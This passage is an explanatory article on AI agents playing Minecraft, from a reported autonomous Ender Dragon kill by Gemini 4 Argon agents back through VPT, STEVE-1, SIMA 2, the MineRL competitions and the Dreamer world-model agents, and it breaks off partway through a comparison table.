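# Gemini 4 Argon's Ender Dragon kill and the history of AI agents in Minecraft

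## What it takes to finish Minecraft, and how software plays it

Minecraft is a video game in which players explore a world of cubic blocks, dig up materials and turn them into tools, weapons and shelter. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that four AI agents running on its Gemini 4 Argon model had defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, after 27 hours and 14 minutes without human input. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) write that, to their knowledge, this is the first time AI agents have completed the game autonomously from start to finish.

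An agent here is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses what to do next. The difficulty of killing the dragon depends on the game's rules, the world's settings, and how much the software connecting the agent to the game does for it.

### Survival mode, seeds and difficulty

Minecraft has no fixed storyline and no score to maximize, as *MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out in presenting a research framework built on the game. Players still treat the death of the Ender Dragon as the end. The game shows its credits afterwards, according to the Minecraft Wiki, a player-written encyclopedia. Finishing the game here means defeating the dragon in survival mode after starting with nothing in a new world.

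A player starts survival mode with no items, 20 points of health and a hunger bar that drains over time. Monsters appear in the dark. A player who dies returns to the starting point, or to a bed if there is one, but loses everything they were carrying, according to the gaming site GameWith. These items stay on the ground for five minutes and then vanish. Everything else stays as it was, including buildings, the contents of chests and any portal the player has lit.

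The world has three parts, called dimensions. Players start in the Overworld, a landscape of forests, deserts, caves and seas. The Nether is a cavern of fire and lava. The dragon lives in the End, a group of islands floating in a void. Players reach the Nether by building a portal. To reach the End, they must find an existing portal underground and switch it on.

Minecraft builds each world from a seed, a number that starts the terrain generator. The Minecraft Wiki's *Seed (level generation)* puts the number of possible seeds at 2^64, or about 18 quintillion. The same seed always produces the same world, as Alan Zucconi's *The World Generation of Minecraft* explains. The choice of seed matters when judging any record, because with a pre-scouted seed, one whose layout is known in advance, a person can tell a program where the important places are and save it hours of searching. With a random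 seed, the program has to find them itself.

Survival mode also has four difficulty levels. The figures below, from the Minecraft Wiki, are points of damage per hit to a player without armor.

| | Peaceful | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blaze, close attack | 0 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Enderman | 0 | 4.5 | 7 | 10.5 |
| Ender Dragon, close attack | 0 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Health at which starvation stops | no hunger | 10 | 1 | 0 (death) |

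An unarmored player at full health therefore survives three direct hits from the dragon on Easy but only one on Normal or Hard. A smaller difference is that on Normal and Hard, monsters grow more dangerous as the days pass and as players spend time in an area, and some begin to appear in armor. On Easy, the formula that controls this never reaches the value at which it starts, so a long game does not bring armored monsters.

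On Peaceful difficulty, most monsters cannot appear, including those that drop the items a player needs to open the portal to the End. A player who stays on Peaceful can therefore reach the dragon only if the world generates with a portal that is already open. The Minecraft Wiki puts the odds of that at one in a trillion for any given portal. There are so many seeds, however, that players have identified over eight million with an open portal, and choosing one of them lets a player skip most of the game.

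Hardcore mode, finally, fixes the difficulty at Hard and gives the player a single life.

### From bare hands to the dragon

Faldor and colleagues divide the route to the dragon into thirteen dependent steps. The early ones follow the technology tree, the chain of tools and materials that leads from wood to diamond. A player can break a tree with bare hands and use the wood to make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. Stone broken by hand yields nothing, so the player needs the wooden pickaxe before making any stone tool. A stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, a furnace turns the ore into metal, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds. Skipping a step fails because a tool that is too weak destroys the block and leaves nothing to pick up.

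Diamond is useful on this route mainly for collecting obsidian, the black rock that frames a Nether portal. Obsidian forms where water flows over a lava source, and according to the Minecraft Wiki, only a diamond pickaxe or a better one can collect it. The frame takes at least ten blocks, and the player lights it with flint and steel. A player can also build the frame without diamonds by carrying lava to the site in iron buckets, pouring it into place and hardening it with water. Either way, the player needs iron first.

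In the Nether, the player has to find a fortress guarded by blazes, flying monsters that throw fireballs and are the only source of blaze rods. Each rod makes two portions of blaze powder, and each portion combines with an ender pearl to make one Eye of Ender. Pearls come from Endermen, tall creatures that teleport and attack anyone who looks at them. Endermen live in both the Overworld and the Nether, so a player can collect pearls at almost any stage, but has to go through the portal to get the powder for the eyes.

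Players use the eyes to find and open the portal to the End. A thrown eye flies toward the nearest stronghold, an underground structure that contains the portal. The portal opens once all twelve of its sockets hold an eye. Each socket has a one-in-ten chance of already holding one, so a player must supply about eleven on average, plus spares because thrown eyes sometimes shatter.

In the End, ten crystals on top of obsidian pillars heal the dragon, so a player usually has to destroy them before doing lasting damage. The player can leave only by killing the dragon or dying. A player who dies can walk back to the stronghold, where the portal is still open, and try again.

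### Why one life and many lives are different problems

Small risks of failure compound over a long chain of steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a player must complete thirteen independent steps, has a 95% chance of completing each one, and loses the game at the first failure. The chance of finishing is 0.95¹³, or about 51%. It drops to 25% if the chance per step is 90%, and to roughly 5% if it is 80%. To win nine games in ten, the player would have to succeed at each step more than 99% of the time.

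Retries make finishing far more likely. A much weaker player who succeeds at each of the 13 steps only half the time has a 1 in 8,192 chance of finishing with a single life. If the same player can repeat each step until it works, and keeps everything achieved so far, failure only adds time. Each step then takes two tries on average, and the whole game takes 26.

What makes the difference is that progress survives. If every failure sent this player back to the first step in a new world, the expected number of tries would follow the formula for a run of *n* successes in a row, each with probability *p*:

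(1/*p*^*n* − 1) / (1 − *p*)

With *p* at one half and *n* at thirteen, that comes to 16,382 tries instead of 26.

Ordinary survival mode lies between these two extremes, but much closer to the forgiving one. A player who dies usually loses some equipment and has to walk back. If that player was carrying all the Eyes of Ender and nobody reaches the dropped Eyes in time, replacing them takes another trip to the Nether. The four Gemini agents died 605 times before they won, whereas in Hardcore mode they would have had one life each.

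The illustration leaves out the fact that retrying helps only when the method can succeed. A player who never works out that the crystals heal the dragon could attack it for days without killing it. To get past a step like that, an agent has to notice that it needs a different method and switch to one.

### Three ways to connect software to the game

An agent's interface determines what it receives from the game and what it can send back. Minecraft research has used three main kinds of interface, and an agent's results with one are weak evidence of how it would perform with another.

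With a **pixels, keyboard and mouse** interface, the agent receives the screen image and sends key presses and mouse movements, as a person would, so no part of the game is simplified for it. To mine iron ore, it must recognize the ore by its speckled texture, judge how far away it is, steer around obstacles, aim, and hold down the mouse button until the block breaks. To craft a pickaxe, it must open a menu and move items into the right squares.

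MineDojo, a framework by Fan and colleagues, is one research simulator with simplified actions. Its agent still sees the game mainly through the screen image. It also receives a list of what it is carrying, its health, its position and compass direction, and the types of the blocks in a small cube around it. At each step it picks one movement and, optionally, one further action such as attacking, placing a block or crafting. It crafts by choosing from a numbered list of recipes. The agent therefore doesn't have to use menus or read small numbers off the screen, but it still has to find things and steer toward them. Fan and colleagues also built a sensor that reports the true type of the blocks in view, but they classed its output as privileged information and left it out of the benchmark's specification.

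The Gemini agents played through Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library that lets a program read exact game data and control a player. A Minecraft server sends each player's computer the contents of the surrounding terrain, including blocks the player can't see. A program using Mineflayer can therefore look up the nearest iron ore in that data and order the player to dig it up. Companion code called the pathfinder plans the route and moves the player along it.

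The Mineflayer library handles seeing, aiming and most of the steering. It also gives the program information that no human player has, such as the location of blocks behind solid rock and the internal state of the dragon. Faldor and colleagues list this among the limits of their result, and add that playing from pixels with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder. The library includes no strategy, so the program has to decide what to fetch, in what order, and what to do when a monster interrupts.

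Unlike a person at a keyboard, who can react at any moment, a language model using the library can react only in ways it wrote into its program before starting it. If a creature attacks and the program doesn't handle attacks, the player stands there taking damage until the program ends.

### How an agent comes to act

A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into actions. In most of this research, the policy is a neural network that produces an action several times a second. Imitation learning trains it to reproduce the actions in recordings of people playing. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error on a numerical reward, so that actions that tend to lead to reward become more frequent and others become less frequent.

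Minecraft provides no such reward, so researchers have to define one. Rewarding only the dragon's death would not work for an agent that starts by acting at random, because it would never kill the dragon and so would get no reward to learn from. Much of the reinforcement learning research on the game has therefore focused on rewards for intermediate steps.

A language-model agent, by contrast, is a large language model run in a loop. It reads a text description of the situation, chooses an action or writes a program, and then reads the result. It can play without having practiced the game, because much of its ability comes from its training text. Faldor and colleagues say that Gemini 4 Argon has extensive knowledge of both Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data.

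### The dragon as a research goal

Before 2022 the standard research platform, MineRL, natively supported only the Overworld, so agents could not reach the dragon. MineDojo opened all three dimensions and included more than three thousand tasks, most of them short, such as shearing a sheep or crafting a sword. One task, "Playthrough", had its own category. The agent starts barehanded in a new world and must defeat the Ender Dragon, and the simulator's state shows whether it has succeeded. Fan and colleagues expected this to take hundreds of thousands of steps, and perhaps many days for a regular human player, and called it one of their moonshot goals.

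The version of the task that MineDojo released is more specific than the paper's. MineDojo's *Benchmarking Suite*, the project's documentation, sets a limit of 115,200 steps, which is eight hours of human play at four actions a second. The source code counts the task as done when the agent has a dragon egg in its inventory. The egg appears on top of the exit portal once the dragon is dead, so the agent also has to collect it, which the paper doesn't require. The Gemini run's win rests on the server's record of the dragon's defeat, and a picture of the End made after the win shows the egg still on the portal. The run meets the paper's definition, but the kill alone would not have passed the check in the code.

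The code also lets researchers fix the seed, give the agent starting equipment or speed up block breaking, so two agents that both finish "Playthrough" may have done quite different things.

Nobody in 2022 was close to building software that could finish Minecraft. Fan and colleagues trained their own agent by reinforcement learning, using a reward model that scored how well the last few frames of play matched a written goal. They had trained the reward model to match pictures to words using narrated YouTube videos of the game. The best-known version of the agent hunted cows successfully in about 84% of trials and beat spiders in about 80%. It never beat Endermen, whose pearls every player needs for the portal. The MineDojo website describes the method as "far from solving the game".

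Language models of the time were not much help either. For many of its tasks, MineDojo supplied advice generated by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. According to the advice for "Playthrough", the player should look for the dragon in the Nether and follow the Endermen, who would lead the way. The dragon is not in the Nether, so an agent that followed this plan would have failed however well it could fight or build.

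The goal was still open three years later. In April 2025, Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* reported that a program had learned to collect diamonds, until then the usual target for Minecraft research, without being shown how. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, called the result a major step forward and killing the Ender Dragon an even bigger target. Clune had been part of a team that worked on the diamond problem by training a program on videos of people playing.

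## Agents trained on video of people playing

The video project that Clune worked on was OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), in which Baker, Akkaya and colleagues set out to recover players' actions from online video. Imitation learning requires data on both what a player saw and what the player did. Online video shows a tree coming closer and a block of wood breaking off, but not the key that moved the player forward or the mouse button the player held down.

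Researchers wanted human examples because an agent using a keyboard and mouse makes almost no progress by trial and error. Their agents chose an action 20 times a second. To get a single log, an agent already facing a tree has to attack for 60 actions in a row. If it attacks at random half the time, its chance of getting the log this way is (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

### Working out which keys the player pressed

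Baker and colleagues paid people to record a small amount of play and used those recordings to label video from the web. Paying for enough recordings to match the amount of video on the web would have cost millions of dollars, by their estimate.

Contractors earned $20 an hour playing a modified version of the game that recorded the screen, every key press and every mouse movement. The researchers used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a neural network that infers the player's actions from the frames before and after them. It takes in 128 frames at a time, or 6.4 seconds of play. On recordings not used in training, it got 90.6% of key presses right and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movements.

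Inferring a past action is easier than choosing the next one because the result is already visible. Suppose a player is standing by a tree and the inventory screen appears in the next frame. The player must have pressed the inventory key. To predict that key press in advance, a model would have to guess what the player was planning, and another player at the same tree might have started chopping. In symbols, where *o* is a frame, *a* is an action, *t* is the present moment and *T* is the end of the clip, the two models estimate

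- inverse dynamics model: *p*(*a*ₜ | *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ, …, *o*_T)
- policy: *π*(*a*ₜ | *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ)

An inverse dynamics model has a much simpler task than a model that imitates players, because it has to capture only how the game responds to each key, not the range of things people do. When Baker and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same recordings, the inverse dynamics model was about a hundred times more data-efficient.

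A model with an overall accuracy of 90.6% can still fail on rare actions. In *Pixels to Keys*, Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) tested inverse dynamics models on the racing game Trackmania and warned that averages can hide such failures. In Minecraft, players open the inventory far less often than they walk forward, but they can't craft without opening a menu.

Baker and colleagues tested the inferred labels more directly by checking whether a policy could learn to craft from them. They trained several labeling models on different amounts of recorded play, then trained a policy on the labels from each. The policies crafted only when the labeling model had trained on at least 10 hours of recordings. Crafting improved quickly up to about 100 hours and then leveled off, so the team had recorded far more than this step needed. A hundred hours would have cost around $2,000.

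Other researchers have since used the same idea outside Minecraft. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) describes a system that recovered clicks and typing from 39,000 YouTube videos of people using computers. Training on this data raised an agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer tasks, from 9.3% to 15.8%.

### What imitation alone achieved

Baker and colleagues searched the web with phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. They removed footage from other game modes and footage with logos or the player's face on screen, which left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labeled every frame.

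They then trained a policy with half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, to give high probability to the labeled actions. Training made this sum as small as possible:

−Σₜ log *π*(*a*ₜ | *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ)

Training took about nine days on 720 graphics processors. People press nothing in 35% of frames, but early versions of the policy were often idle more than 95% of the time, so the researchers removed idle frames from the data.

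In tests, the policy played in new survival worlds for 60 minutes at a time, or 72,000 actions. It chopped trees, made planks and sometimes built a crafting table. It also swam, hunted animals, took items from village chests and climbed by jumping and placing blocks under its feet. But it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors, and it got no further along the technology tree.

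Further imitation training on narrower data improved the policy, but the gains depended on the data. After training on about 3,000 hours of video from the opening minutes of new games, the policy got better at what it could already do, making 2.5 times as many crafting tables, but learned no new skills. Training on about 420 hours of contractors building a simple house taught it to make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone and craft stone tools, which takes a proficient player a median of 2.3 minutes.

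Baker and colleagues varied how many hours of play a policy learned from before it trained on the house recordings. Only policies that had first learned from the full 70,000 hours made stone tools.

### What reinforcement learning added

In the last stage, the agent's goal was to make a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes, or 12,000 actions. Proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes. The agent earned points for 15 kinds of item on the way, from an eighth of a point for a log to eight points for the pickaxe. Dying did not end an attempt.

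The team used a smaller policy of about 248 million parameters to save computing power, and trained it over roughly 1.4 million attempts. The table shows how much the starting point affected the results.

| Training | Length of an episode | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of web video | 60 minutes | Crafting table |
| The same, then imitation of early-game video | 60 minutes | Crafting table, more often |
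| Web video, then imitation of house building | 60 minutes | Stone tools |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 10 minutes | Occasional sticks; logs never reliable |
| Web video, then reinforcement learning | 10 minutes | Iron ore and a furnace, but no smelted iron |
| Web video, early-game video, then reinforcement learning | 10 minutes | Diamond pickaxe |

The agent in the last row made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, collected diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal did so in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes, respectively. Earlier programs had found diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute episodes, always with simplified controls. Baker and colleagues knew of no earlier program that had made a diamond pickaxe.

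The agent therefore matched people at finding diamonds, but after finding them it made the pickaxe only about one time in eight, while people did so about four times in five. The pickaxe takes three diamonds and two sticks, so finding one diamond is not enough.

Reinforcement learning produced everything beyond stone tools, but it depended on what imitation had already taught. The web videos included people smelting iron, for example, and the policy may have picked up some ability to do it without ever getting far enough to try. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to erase an unused skill of this kind while the agent is still practicing on wood. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the original policy:

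*ρ* · KL(*π*_original, *π*_new)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are, and *ρ* sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers started with a high weight and gradually lowered it. Without the penalty, the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, all of which it could get before this stage.

### STEVE-1 and short instructions

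The VPT agent could not take instructions. It did whatever a player would probably do next, or pursued the one goal it had trained on. Baker and colleagues tried to change this by training a version on about 17,000 hours of video with captions of the players' speech. Given the sentence "I'm going to collect dirt", it collected more dirt. It did not respond to requests to hunt or pick flowers. When the researchers asked for a wooden pickaxe, it often made a stone one if it had the materials.

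Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues at the University of Toronto (2023) found a cheaper and more effective method. In *STEVE-1*, they combined the VPT policy with MineCLIP, the model that the MineDojo team had trained to match video with words. MineCLIP turns a 16-frame clip into a list of numbers that represents its content.

The researchers took about a month's worth of recorded play, picked moments in it at random, and treated what was happening at each moment as the goal of the preceding actions. If a player was holding dirt at one of these moments, the actions before it became an example of how to get dirt. This gave them goals for all the recordings without anyone writing descriptions. They trained the policy to predict each action from the frames so far and the numbers MineCLIP produced for the goal.

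A second, small network converted written instructions into the same kind of numbers. It learned from 2,000 instructions that people had paired with clips, plus 8,000 instructions written by a language model.

The policy still tended to ignore its instructions, so at each step the researchers ran it both with and without the goal and exaggerated the difference:

score = (1 + *λ*) × (score with goal) − *λ* × (score without goal)

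With a well-chosen *λ*, the agent collected 15 times as much wood as with *λ* at zero. The computing for STEVE-1 cost $60, which added about 1% to the cost of the VPT model.

STEVE-1 reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks, most of which took a single step and no more than two and a half minutes. When told to get dirt, it collected 75 times as much as a VPT agent without instructions. However, its results depended heavily on wording. It collected an average of 9 blocks when told to "get dirt", and 27 when the instruction repeated the request in several different ways.

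The agent had a larger weakness in tasks with more than one step. Lifshitz and colleagues asked it to make planks, which requires wood, and to build a tower, which requires blocks. It almost never succeeded when given only the final goal. When they told it to gather the material first and switched to the final goal after a fixed time, it made planks in 70% of attempts and built a tower in 50%.

### SIMA 2 and a game it had not trained on

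Google DeepMind's SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) project trained one agent to play many 3D games. The first version learned more than 600 short skills, such as climbing a ladder or opening a map, according to Google DeepMind's announcement *SIMA 2* (2025). The project's first paper, *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), reported that some basic skills carried over to games the agent had never played, but that it still could not do many tasks.

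In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) replaced the core of the agent with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's language model. SIMA 2 plays from pixels with a keyboard and mouse. Most of its training data is recordings of people playing, paired with instructions that describe what they are doing. The team recorded the key presses directly, so it did not need an inverse dynamics model. It later used reinforcement learning to reward the agent for completing tasks that a program could check.

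Without this training, Gemini's knowledge of games was not enough to play them well. The SIMA Team tested unmodified Gemini models in the ten games and research environments that SIMA 2 had trained in. Even after the team had worked considerably on the models' instructions, Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%.

The team used Minecraft, which was not one of the ten, to test how well SIMA 2 could handle an unfamiliar game. They chose 50 MineDojo tasks in fighting, gathering and crafting, and set each one in 15 starting worlds. SIMA 1 completed only two of the 50 tasks, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 completed 26, including mining coal and fighting zombies and skeletons, though this count does not measure how reliably it completed each one.

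For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft. These players succeeded on about 19% of their first attempts at 16 of the tasks. The SIMA Team warns against reading much into this figure. People tended to run out of time and learned the game within two or three tasks, while the agent tended to search badly. SIMA 2 was also less of a beginner than these players in one respect, because it had general knowledge of Minecraft from Gemini's training.

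The 50 tasks did not include "Playthrough", MineDojo's dragon task. The SIMA Team says the agent still struggles with long, multi-step tasks and precise control, and that its memory is kept short so it can respond quickly. To work around the short memory, the team had Gemini Pro watch the game, keep a written summary and give SIMA 2 one instruction at a time. Together the two models built a campfire by following a diagram.

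### How far these agents got toward the dragon

The VPT agent went furthest. At its best, it had a diamond pickaxe, which a player needs to mine obsidian for a Nether portal, but it did not build one. STEVE-1 and SIMA 2 were better at following instructions, but they were tested on separate, mostly short tasks. None of the three projects reported an agent collecting blaze rods, finding a stronghold or fighting the dragon.

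The VPT agent's rewards stopped at diamonds and diamond pickaxes, and each attempt ended after 10 minutes, so its training gave it no incentive to go further. Researchers could have added rewards for obsidian, blaze rods and the later steps, but each would have required more design work and longer training. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) notes that earlier agents relied on hand-designed rewards, recordings of expert actions or both to solve long Minecraft tasks. The goal for Dreamer 4, a later agent that also learns from recorded play, was still diamonds rather than the dragon.

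Longer attempts would also have required better memory. During reinforcement learning, the VPT agent processed 6.4 seconds of play at a time and carried over some information from earlier stretches. A player on the way to the dragon may need to find a chest or portal again hours after leaving it.

Researchers in 2026 are still trying to combine planning with control from the screen. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) describes an agent in which one part tracks the goal and revises the plan, while another turns each subtask into key presses and mouse movements. Control also remains unreliable. *3A-VLA* (2026) reports an agent that outperformed its rivals on three large groups of Minecraft tasks, but its success rates were only 33.5% to 35.4%.

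## Reinforcement-learning agents that reached diamonds

Other researchers had already been working toward diamonds for three years when the VPT agent made its diamond pickaxe in 2022. They wanted agents that could learn by trial and error with far less practice, or without human examples. The two best-known agents, DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4, did much of their learning inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of actions.

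### Why diamonds, and why they are hard to learn

Obtaining a diamond became a standard target through a series of competitions called MineRL. In *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, Guss, Codel and colleagues (2019) chose it because the task is long but progress is easy to measure. Diamonds are 2 to 10 times rarer than other ores and lie deep underground. A player must first obtain eleven other items, from a log to an iron pickaxe. The whole task takes an experienced player about 20 minutes.

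Rewarding an agent only for the diamond fails for the same reason as rewarding it only for the dragon. An agent that starts with random actions practically never earns the reward. Even after a success, it has to work out which of more than 20,000 actions mattered. Guss and colleagues give drowning as a smaller example of this second problem. Agents find it hard to learn to cross water because many actions separate the mistake from the death.

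In their early tests, trial and error achieved little even at the first step, gathering wood. They placed agents in a forest with an iron axe and gave one point per log, up to 64. A standard reinforcement learning method averaged 3.7 points, and random actions averaged 3.8. A policy trained to imitate recordings of human play averaged 43.9, and people got all 64.

### The 2019 MineRL competition

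The organizers hoped that human examples would let agents learn from less practice. They ran a public Minecraft server and recorded the game data of players who had agreed to take part, paying them in in-game currency. The resulting dataset had more than 60 million recorded moments, or about 830 hours of play at 20 moments per second. Each moment paired what the player saw with what the player did. Because the recordings held game data rather than finished video, the organizers could redraw the same play with different textures.

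Each agent saw a 64-by-64-pixel image and a list of its items. It moved and turned much as a person would but crafted by choosing the item it wanted, without opening a menu. An episode lasted up to 15 minutes. The agent earned 1 point for its first log, and the points roughly doubled with each further item, reaching 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for a diamond. A perfect episode was worth 1,571 points.

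MineRL's limits on training were strict by the standards of the time. Finalists had 8 million game frames, or roughly 110 hours of play, and six days of computing, according to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020). OpenAI's program for the game Dota had used more than 11,000 years of play. MineRL finalists submitted their training code, and the organizers ran it from scratch in a version of the game with unfamiliar textures and altered actions. The rules banned hand-written behavior.

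None of the 662 submissions obtained a diamond. The winning team averaged 61.61 points over 100 episodes. An agent that always stopped after obtaining stone would score 35, and one that also made a furnace and a stone pickaxe would score 99. In its best episodes, the winning agent obtained the next-to-last item that a diamond requires.

Human recordings helped under these limits. Seven of the top nine teams used them, and the second-placed team scored 42.41 by training on them alone, with no practice in the game. The ninth-placed team used only reinforcement learning and scored 7.87.

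### Diamonds with hand-designed help

Two years later, the organizers added a second track with no limits on training or hand-written code. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) reports that entrants in this track obtained the competition's first diamonds. The winning team, WinOrGoHome, got 21 in 100 episodes.

That team used reinforcement learning but built much of its own knowledge of Minecraft into the agent. It reduced the controls to 20 useful actions, blocked some of them when they made no sense, and designed a more elaborate set of rewards. The agent also practiced for 2.5 billion frames, or about four years of play. The runner-up wrote most of its agent's behavior by hand and used learning only for chopping trees. Its agent got diamonds in 10% of episodes.

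WinOrGoHome's result is far above the figure of about 0.1% that Baker and colleagues gave for programs before VPT. In the restricted track, which kept the limit of 8 million frames, the best score rose only to 76.97.

### How DreamerV3 learns

DreamerV3 is a general reinforcement learning program from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues first described it in a 2023 draft, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, and published the final version in Nature in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. They used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots. Danijar Hafner told Scientific American that the team built the whole program without the diamond task in mind.

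The program has three neural networks: a world model, a critic that estimates how much reward a situation will lead to, and an actor that chooses actions. The actor is the policy. Training repeats four steps:

1. The actor plays the real game, and the program stores what happens.
2. The world model trains on stretches of stored play, learning to predict what each action leads to.
3. Starting from moments in the stored play, the actor continues inside the world model. It chooses actions, and the model predicts the results and the rewards. The critic and the actor learn from these predicted sequences.
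4. The improved actor goes back to the real game and collects new experience.

The world model does not predict the next screen image directly. It compresses each observation *x* into a short code *z* and keeps a running memory *h* of what has happened so far. With *a* for an action and *t* for the present moment, its main parts are

- memory: *h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁)
- code, with the observation available: *z*ₜ ~ *q*(*z*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *x*ₜ)
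- predicted code, without it: *ẑ*ₜ ~ *p*(*ẑ*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

Training brings the predicted code closer to the code computed from the real observation. Once the two are close, the model can feed its own predictions back into its memory and keep predicting without the game. Other parts of the network predict the reward and whether the episode has ended. Another part reconstructs the original image from the code, so the code has to keep the important details.

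This reconstruction gives the network something to learn at every step, even when no reward arrives for minutes. Hafner and colleagues switched off different learning signals on 14 tasks and found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction and much less on predicting rewards.

The actor tries to maximize the return, a sum of future rewards *r* in which later rewards count for less:

*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + 0.997 *r*ₜ₊₁ + 0.997² *r*ₜ₊₂ + …

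Each predicted sequence is only 16 steps long, which is less than a second in Minecraft, so the critic estimates the return from the point where the sequence stops. Training makes an action more likely if its return is higher than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it is lower. A small bonus for varied behavior keeps the actor from settling on one strategy too early.

Hafner describes the program as imagining the future, which it does during training. During play, the actor responds directly to the current code and memory, without looking ahead.

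### What DreamerV3 achieved

In the diamond task, the agent earned one point per episode for each of the same 12 items as in MineRL, from the first log to the diamond. It also lost a hundredth of a point for each heart of health it lost, and gained the same amount for each heart it regained. An episode ended when the agent died or after 30 minutes, and the next one started in a new random world so the agent could not get used to a single map.

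Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents for 100 million steps each, or about 58 days of play, and all ten found at least one diamond. In the paper's first draft, 24 of 40 agents had found one, the earliest after 29 million steps, or about 17 days of play.

Finding one diamond during training is an easy standard to meet, however, because an agent played at least 2,700 episodes and needed to succeed in only one. By the end of training, agents obtained diamonds in 0.4% of episodes. At that rate, an agent would need up to 125 hours of play per diamond. The agents' average score was 9.1 points out of about 12.

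Hafner told Scientific American that Dreamer needs around nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond. That is close to the 8.9 days that a complete training run took on one graphics processor. The program ran 64 copies of the game at once, so the agent's total playing time was about 58 days.

The researchers also made the game easier to control in several ways:

- **Breaking blocks.** Blocks broke faster than normal, because an actor that picks its actions partly at random rarely keeps hitting one for long enough. The first draft lists this change as a limitation.
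- **Jumping.** The program held the jump key down for 200 milliseconds, because a press lasting one step did not always produce a jump.
- **Crafting.** The agent chose the item to make, as in MineRL. Kanervisto and colleagues note that a single if-then rule is enough to craft an item this way once the materials are there.

The agent also received exact counts of its items and a record of the most it had held of each, which showed the milestones it had already passed.

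The task was still hard with these changes. Hafner and colleagues gave three other reinforcement learning methods the same task and amount of practice. Some got as far as an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

### Dreamer 4 and learning without the game

DreamerV3 had to play constantly to improve. With a physical robot, that much trial and error would be slow and could be dangerous. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap therefore set the challenge of reaching diamonds by learning only from recordings, without practicing in the game.

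Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of play by the contractors OpenAI had hired for VPT. All of this video came with the players' recorded key presses and mouse movements. Training had three phases:

1. The world model learned to predict the next video frames from the previous frames and the player's actions.
2. The researchers added a policy and a reward model to the same network. The policy learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular item. The reward model learned to recognize success from the events logged in the recordings.
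3. The policy practiced inside the world model, starting from recorded moments. The reward model scored the predicted play, and reinforcement learning improved the policy. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from how people play.

Hafner and colleagues then tested the finished agent in the real game for 1,000 episodes of up to an hour each in random worlds. It played from the screen image with a keyboard and mouse, and had to craft items through the game's menus. Reaching a diamond this way takes more than 20,000 actions.

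The agent made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%, but obtained diamonds in 0.7%, or seven episodes. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be half or twice as high.

Practice in the world model improved the policy beyond imitation, with larger gains on harder items. The researchers also trained an imitation policy that started from Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on a much larger body of images and text. It made iron pickaxes in 11% of episodes. The VPT policy, tested without its reinforcement learning stage, rarely made anything more advanced than sticks, although it had learned from about a hundred times as much video.

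#### How accurate the simulator was

A policy trained in a simulator can learn only what the simulator gets right, so Hafner and colleagues tested their world model by having a person play inside it with a mouse and keyboard. The person attempted 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. The person completed five in the best earlier Minecraft world model, partly because that model tended to fill the scene with structures nobody had built.

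The Dreamer 4 model took only the last 9.6 seconds into account, so it could not reliably keep track of anything that had been out of view for longer. Inventory items also sometimes blurred or changed into others. Both weaknesses would matter more on the longer route to the dragon.

The researchers separately tested how much of the video needed recorded actions. They trained the model on all 2,541 hours but gave it the actions for only 100. On two measures of image similarity, it gained 85% and 100% of the benefit of having all the actions. In another version, they supplied actions only for the Overworld, so the model saw the Nether and the End only in video without actions. It still predicted the effects of actions there fairly well, with 76% and 80% of the full benefit. This suggests that future world models could learn mostly from ordinary web video, including video of dragon fights. The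 experiment measured only prediction, and the agent's goal was still to get diamonds.

### What each "first" means

Several of these projects claimed a first, and whether each claim holds depends on its exact wording. The table compares the agents' training and results, with VPT included for reference. The rates are not directly comparable because the controls and time limits differed.

| Agent | Learned from | Controls | Time limit | Episodes with a diamond |
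|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome (2021) | About 35,000 hours of practice | 20 hand-designed actions | 15 minutes | 21% |
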